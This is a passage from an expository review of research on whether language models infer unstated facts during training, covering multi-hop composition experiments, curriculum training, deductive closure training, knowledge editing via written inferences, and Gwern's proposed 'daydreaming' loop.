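Training has no process that would run the rounds. An update on "A(1) implies A(2)" makes that sentence more probable, but it doesn't fetch "A(2) implies A(3)" from another document, join the two and store the result. If the result appeared in the weights by accident, the loss would not fall, because no document contains "A(1) implies A(3)". Without a stored result, the next round would have nothing to build on. Lampinen and colleagues' networks failed at a single unrequested step, even with thousands of worked examples of the same kind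 of step.

Besides having enough layers, a model answering on demand has to work out which facts to retrieve, which Evans told his audience can be very hard. The question mentions only A(100). To work backwards, the model would have to recall what implies A(100), but the document puts A(99) first, and models fail at this kind of reversed lookup. To work forwards, the model would have to know to begin with A(1).

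The model could avoid all this by giving each statement a position on a line and treating every earlier statement as implying every later one. A hundred positions would then represent all 4,950 implications, with no rounds of joining. Llama did something like this with the invented tokens that it learned to order. The method only works because this chain is so regular, and it would not help with a hundred facts that each involve a different relation.

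### A small network that solved a large search

The best evidence against the case so far comes from Wang and colleagues, who also trained networks to compare entities. Their data covered 1,000 entities, each with 20 attributes such as age, and each attribute had 20 possible values. In the basic task, the network learned the values and then had to identify which of two entities was older. After grokking, it could do this even for entities whose values had appeared only as atomic facts, although the same kind of network failed on such facts in two-hop questions. The comparison works because neither lookup depends on the result of the other. The lower layers find both ages at the same time and the upper layers compare them, so combining several facts doesn't always require a long chain of steps.

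The researchers then made the task much harder by leaving out a tenth of the values. Suppose the training data includes the facts that Ann is younger than Bob, that Bob is 30, that Dan is 40 and that Dan is younger than Cat. Ann must then be younger than Cat, although neither of their ages is in the data. To work this out, a solver has to pick out Bob and Dan from many candidates. Each person in a question appeared in more than 50 facts on average, and each person who could serve as a link appeared in more than 900.

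Wang and colleagues gave the same problems to two leading models of 2024, with the facts written out in the prompt. The prompt contained either all of the roughly 28,000 facts about one attribute or a selection of about 5,400 that was enough to work out the answer. The three possible answers were equally common, so guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

| Model | Immediate answer | With a chain of thought |
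|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, selected facts | 33.3% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, all facts | 28.7% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, selected facts | 37.3% | 12.0% |
| Grokked eight-layer network, facts in its weights | 99.3% | – |

Gemini scored below chance with a chain of thought because it often concluded that the facts did not settle the question. The comparison shows that training can organise facts so that a hard question becomes easy. It was uneven, because the small network had trained on these facts at great length and the large models were given them once. It also provides little evidence about how the small network would compare with current models.

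The network succeeded by working out most of the missing ages, which it had never been trained to state. When the researchers asked for these ages directly, it usually gave the right value. This is a clear case of a model deriving new facts during training. With the ages already in its weights, the network could answer the hard question the same way as the basic one, by comparing two stored numbers.

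Working out an age was easier than the size of the search suggests. Each person with a missing age appeared in about 54 comparisons with people whose ages were in the data. There were 20 possible ages, so if ages and comparisons are random, the chance that at least one of those 54 people is the same age is 1 − (19/20)^54, or about 94%. For most of the missing ages, a single training sentence such as "Ann is the same age as Bob" gave the answer, and dozens of other sentences were consistent with it.

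This result weakens two premises of the case. The first is that a network must store every conclusion separately, but here about 2,000 missing values settle nearly 200,000 comparisons between the entities concerned. The second is that deriving an unstated fact never reduces the loss. Ann's age does not occur in the text, but it helps to predict all 54 sentences that compare her with someone else, so representing it reduces the loss. The same was true of the hidden cities and functions in Treutlein and colleagues' experiments. It is not true of "A(1) implies A(3)" in the chain of premises, or of the birthplace of Russ's spouse, because neither helps to predict any sentence in the training data.

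The limit on depth still applies, because the network never had to follow a long chain when it answered. It also trained on about 545,000 comparisons, so it had plenty of practice with the kind of question it was tested on.

### Easier questions first

A network needs far fewer questions to learn long chains if it first learns short ones. Yao and colleagues trained a network on two-hop questions, then added three-hop questions and finally four-hop ones. It reached perfect accuracy with 100,000 four-hop questions instead of two million. Even with the 132,000 easier questions included, the total was less than an eighth of the original number. The network learned to find the first bridge entity early on, and the later stages built on that. Longer chains still needed more questions, since three hops took twice as many as two, and four hops took five times as many.

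Wang, Nichani and colleagues proved that the number of examples needed can grow only as a power of k and N, rather than exponentially, if a network trains on chains of one step, then two, four, eight and so on. Each new layer learns to join two results from the layer below. In their experiments, a five-layer network learned chains of 16 steps over five items. A more standard transformer learned nothing useful from 100,000 four-step examples, but it learned the task when the same number of examples was divided among one, two and four steps.

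The two teams disagree about whether the order of training examples matters. Wang, Nichani and colleagues proved that presenting easy and hard examples together works as well as presenting them in stages, because a layer cannot start to learn until the layer below it has learned. Yao and colleagues found only modest gains from mixing, and their network still needed two million four-hop questions. The proof uses a simplified transformer, with some weights fixed in advance and a separate output for each chain length. That may be why mixing works better in the proof than in the experiment with an ordinary language model.

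These results weaken the assumption that long chains need an unmanageable number of examples, but they do not supply the signal missing from the 100-premise chain, because the easier questions come with their answers. A text that explains a subject step by step may state many intermediate conclusions, which would give a model some of this help, while a text that contains only the premises would give it none.

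Newer models weaken a different premise, that one forward pass leaves no room for chaining real facts. Gemini 3 Pro's scores on contrived two-hop and three-hop questions would be hard to explain if current models used up all their layers on one lookup. But accuracy still falls quickly as hops are added. A model that makes each join 60% of the time will answer a ten-hop question, which needs nine joins, about 1% of the time. To get half of such questions right, it would need to make each join about 93% of the time.

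## What changes when the inferences are written out and trained on?

A model can store the result of a long chain of reasoning if it writes the reasoning out and then trains on the conclusion. Suppose its prompt states that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing. The model can easily write "Russ's spouse was born in Showing". If that sentence goes into its training data, the model can learn it like any other atomic fact, and the two-hop question "Where was Russ's spouse born?" then needs only one lookup. Each written conclusion can also serve as a premise for the next, so the model's number of layers doesn't limit the length of the chain.

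When inferences are written out and trained on, the reasoning takes place in text before the weights change, so it is not derivation during training. The written inferences supply the step of joining premises, which training lacked in the chain of 100 premises.

### Writing, checking and training

Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, turned this into a procedure. The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from them. One model, Llama 2 7B, does all the writing and checking:

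1. Start from a seed statement, which can come from a trusted source or from the model itself.
2. Prompt the model to write statements that follow from the seed and others that contradict it.
3. Optionally, ask the model whether each statement really does follow from the seed or contradict it, and discard those it isn't confident about.
4. Ask the model how likely each statement is to be true, and choose the most probable set of verdicts that is logically consistent.
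5. Fine-tune the model on the statements judged true.

In step 4, the probability of a set of verdicts is the product of the probabilities of the individual verdicts. If the seed is true, everything that follows from it must be true and everything that contradicts it must be false. Suppose the model gives a 60% chance to the seed "Country music originated in the United Kingdom", 10% to a statement that follows from it, and 90% to one that contradicts it. Accepting the seed means accepting the first statement and rejecting the second, which gives 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.006. Rejecting the seed allows any verdicts on the other two, and the most probable set gives 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.324. The procedure therefore rejects the seed, even though the model gave it a 60% chance on its own. When the researchers want to teach the model a new fact, they fix the seed as true, and the check only removes statements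 that don't fit it.

Akyürek and colleagues tested the filter on CREAK, a collection of true and false claims. Llama judged 71.7% of the claims correctly when prompted with a few examples. After training on its own filtered statements, it judged 83.5% correctly, but only 77.5% when the researchers skipped step 4. These are averages of three runs, each uncertain by about three points, so the filter probably helped. Adding step 3 nearly halved the number of training statements and left accuracy about the same, at 83.7%.

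The weakness is that the same model generates and checks the statements, so a false statement can pass every step if it agrees with the model's other errors. This matters more in longer chains. Deriving "A(1) implies A(100)" takes 98 joins. If each join were right 95% of the time, with independent errors, all of them would be right in only 0.7% of attempts. At 99% per join, the figure would be 37%. Akyürek and colleagues tested only one layer of implications, so their results don't show how well the filter works when conclusions are used as premises for further inferences.

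In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) instead select the written statements by how well a model answers questions after training on them. Their model writes several sets of implications of a passage. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the model on each set, test the copies on questions without showing them the passage, and train the model to write more like the best set. Accuracy on these questions rose from 33.5% to 47.0%. But the sets can include restatements as well as inferences, and the selection favors whatever improves the answers, whether or not it is true.

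### The same facts with and without the inferences

For the questions in this table, Akyürek and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning on new facts with fine-tuning that also used the model's written implications.

| Question | Facts only | With written implications |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop questions after 10 new facts | 0.7% | 41.7% |
| Multi-hop questions after 1,000 new facts | 4.1% | 12.3% |
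| Name the child, when training named the parent | 2.2% | 48.3% |
| Name the person, when training gave the description second | 3.7% | 10.7% |

For the multi-hop questions, the model first recalled other facts about the same topic and then combined them with the new one. Without that step, accuracy after ten new facts was 20.0%. The ten-fact figures are rough because they come from about 30 questions per run. For the reversed questions, the researchers used the same general prompt as for CREAK and didn't ask specifically for reversals. The result in the third row is more impressive for that reason, though the last row shows how much a general prompt can miss.

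Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, which preceded the codebook experiments on latent learning. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts in the prompt, through ordinary fine-tuning, or through fine-tuning with added inferences. To produce the inferences, they used local and global prompts. In a local prompt, they gave a model one sentence and asked for rewordings and anything that followed from it. In a global prompt, they gave it the whole training set and asked for every consequence of one chosen document.

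Gemini was tested on the invented celebrities from the reversal-curse experiments and had to pick the right name from four. It was almost always right when the facts were in the prompt, and about as accurate after fine-tuning with added inferences. After ordinary fine-tuning, its accuracy was near zero, below the 25% expected from guessing. The model had learned to prefer names that came after a description in training, and the correct name never did. The near-zero score therefore reflects a bias towards the wrong names as well as a missing inference. The local prompt also contained an example of a reversed comparison, so it came close to asking for the tested answers.

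The richest dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short documents, with nonsense words replacing the real ones. Some questions required an inference, such as concluding that "gruds" are "rony" because gruds are a type of "abmes" and abmes are rony. Adding written-out inferences to the training data improved accuracy on these questions and on reversals, and in many cases the model did better than when it was given the documents in its prompt. Questions about a category whose only stated fact was its parent category remained very hard.

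The original documents already implied everything in the added sentences, at least when the inferences were correct, so the improvement must come from the extra computation, which made the implied facts easier to retrieve. Accuracy also rose on rewordings of facts the documents stated, so part of the improvement comes from varied wording, as in the experiments with paraphrases. Still, the comparison is good evidence that writing out the inferences added something that fine-tuning on the documents alone did not.

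Gemini still scored above chance on two-premise deductions and on some reversals in the category data after ordinary fine-tuning, without any added inferences. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that associations could explain this. A model trained on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may assign a higher probability to "All X include Z" simply because it associates the words. If so, the model reached some valid conclusions by a process that would also produce invalid ones.

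### Does the model learn to reason, or only more answers?

If training on written inferences taught a model to use its facts, it should also do better on inferences that were not written out. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* by adding two-hop text to the pretraining data. They invented 100,000 people, each with a friend and an enemy, and wrote ordinary biographies for all of them but two-hop text about only one group. They pretrained small GPT-2 models from scratch, fine-tuned them on questions about 75% of that group, and tested them on the other 25% and on the people outside the group.

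| Two-hop text added to pretraining | People in the added text | People outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that name the bridge entity | 2% | 2% |
| Sentences that leave it out | 54% | 1% |
| Both kinds, as sentences and as bare data triples | 76% | 1% |

None of the nine text mixtures that Karmim and colleagues tried helped the models answer two-hop questions about people outside the group, although in the mixtures shown here the models could recall most of those people's individual facts. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at 1% or 2% for people both inside and outside the group. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations about particular people instead of a reusable way to combine facts. The models are tiny by current standards, and the people outside the group were linked only to one another, so the models had no practice using either fact in those people's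 questions for two-hop inferences.

The first row matters for anyone who wants to train on written reasoning. If a training sentence gives the birth year of Zinedine's friend Thierry, the model can predict the year from Thierry's name and ignore Zinedine. The sentence therefore doesn't train it to answer when the question leaves Thierry out. For the model to give the conclusion immediately, the training text has to state it without the intermediate step.

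Much better results come from Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*. They put each new fact, such as a change of chief executive at McDonald's, into a short story. The model then recalls related facts, such as the company's slogan, and writes questions that combine them with the new one. An automatic filter removes questions that don't require the new fact. A "teacher" copy of the model answers the remaining questions with the story in its prompt, and a "student" copy learns to give the same answers, usually without the story. The training minimises

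D_KL( p_teacher(answer | story, question) ‖ p_student(answer | question) )

where D_KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. It is zero when they match.

After training on written-out inferences, Qwen3-32B answered 89.0% of multi-hop questions about counterfactual edits correctly when it had to answer immediately. With the same teacher and student, training only on direct questions about the new facts gave 36.0%. The gain was much smaller for realistic changes, such as a new official or company head, where accuracy rose from 88.7% to 93.8%. On questions that needed two or three new facts at once, accuracy rose from 62.5% to 71.9%.

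The model did not always keep using the counterfactual facts when it reasoned further. When a model trained only on final answers used a chain of thought at test time, its accuracy fell from 89.0% to 43.6%. In one case it recalled the new fact, labelled it "fictional" and went back to what it had learned in pretraining. When training also included the teacher's written reasoning, accuracy with a chain of thought rose to 83.0%.

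Shi found that the same kind of training hardly helped on questions where the new fact comes first and an old fact second. In that order, the answer is never the item the model has just learned. Plain fine-tuning scored about 30% on these questions. A version of Gao and colleagues' method scored 34% to 38% on the three models. CaKE, which has another language model write practice questions for each edit, scored 27% to 34%. CaKE helped on other questions, but according to Shi only where its training text already contained the answer.

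The two results aren't directly comparable because Shi used smaller models and only about five written questions per edit, while the scores Gao and colleagues report cover a wider range of multi-hop questions. But Shi's finding about CaKE and Karmim and colleagues' table point to the same limit. Models trained on written inferences reliably learn the conclusions those inferences contain, but there is much less evidence that they learn to draw other conclusions.

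### The wording of a fact

A model can also learn to use a fact from text that never states it. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) invented 20 pairs of facts, such as that the capital of Andoria is Copperton and that Copperton is famous for its lion. They wrote each fact in two ways. One version used ten plain sentences like "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton." The other gave each of several cities a colour, for that passage only, and then gave the colour of Andoria's capital, so the reader has to match the colours to find the city.

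After fine-tuning on either version, Llama 3 8B could answer direct questions perfectly. The other questions separated the two.

| Question | Plain sentences | Colour passages |
|---|---|---|
| Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with a list of options | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Which of two cities' famous animals is faster? | 65.0% | 84.0% |
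| Which animal is Andoria's capital famous for? | 38.8% | 92.5% |

The models trained on plain sentences gave "Copperton" about the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is" as after "The capital city of Andoria is not". They had mostly learned which words occur together. In the colour passages, Andoria appears with several cities equally often, so knowing which words occur together isn't enough to predict the final colour. The model has to use the fact as an intermediate step.

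Scores in the second column are high even for plain sentences, although other researchers found reversed and two-hop questions about invented facts close to impossible for models. The prompts here included five worked examples and the dataset is very small, so the difference between the columns is more informative than either column alone. Rewriting real facts recently added to Wikipedia as colour passages also raised multi-hop accuracy, from 61.3% to 74.6%.

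Models can learn more from plain sentences than they usually do. A model stops learning from them once it predicts them perfectly, because the loss cannot fall any further. Zhang and colleagues reset the upper two thirds of Llama's layers to their original weights and trained it again on the same sentences, without adding any inferences. This raised two-hop accuracy from 38.8% to 51.2%. Together with the colour passages, this result is evidence that gradient updates can extract usable facts without written conclusions when doing so lowers the loss.

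### Searching for conclusions in the background

All these procedures start from a known fact or a small set of documents. A pretraining corpus is too large to fit in a global prompt, and most of what it implies would come from pairs of facts that nobody has thought to combine.

In a question quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why models that have memorised nearly all human knowledge had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He argued that a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two different things cause the same symptom and see a cure. The blogger who posted the question had joked in 2023 that models had made such connections but people hadn't asked for them, and was less sure by the time of the post.

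In *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), the pseudonymous writer Gwern suggests that the models lack any background thinking. They work only when someone gives them a task, and they don't learn from what they write. Gwern proposes a loop that would run continuously:

1. Pick two stored facts or concepts at random.
2. Have a model write down any connection it can find that isn't obvious.
3. Have a second model score the idea for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
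4. Save the good ideas, or train on them, so that later rounds can combine them with others.

The loop depends on good ideas being easier to recognise than to produce. It only needs to combine two facts at a time, because it can combine a saved result with a third fact later. In the chain of 100 premises, 98 of the 4,851 possible pairs of stated implications join directly, so a random pair would succeed about 2% of the time. Among a million mostly unrelated facts, nearly all of the roughly 500 billion pairs would be useless. Gwern also warns that a generator that tries enough ideas will find some that the critic wrongly accepts, and asks whether outside checks are needed before saving them.

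Gwern calls the extra computation a "daydreaming tax" and, based on people, puts a rough upper bound on it of 20 units for each unit of useful work. A good solution to a single task might cost 100 times as much as an ordinary answer. Few users would pay that for an occasional insight, so Gwern expects developers to run the search themselves and train cheaper models on the results. The essay reports no experiment, and these figures are guesses.

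Patel's premise that models discover nothing is now in doubt, because in 2026 AI developers published new mathematical results that they credit to their models. Mathematics is still quite different from his example of noticing a cure. The results are relevant to out-of-context reasoning only if the model reached them without writing out the steps. A proof found through a long chain of thought would be another success for written reasoning.
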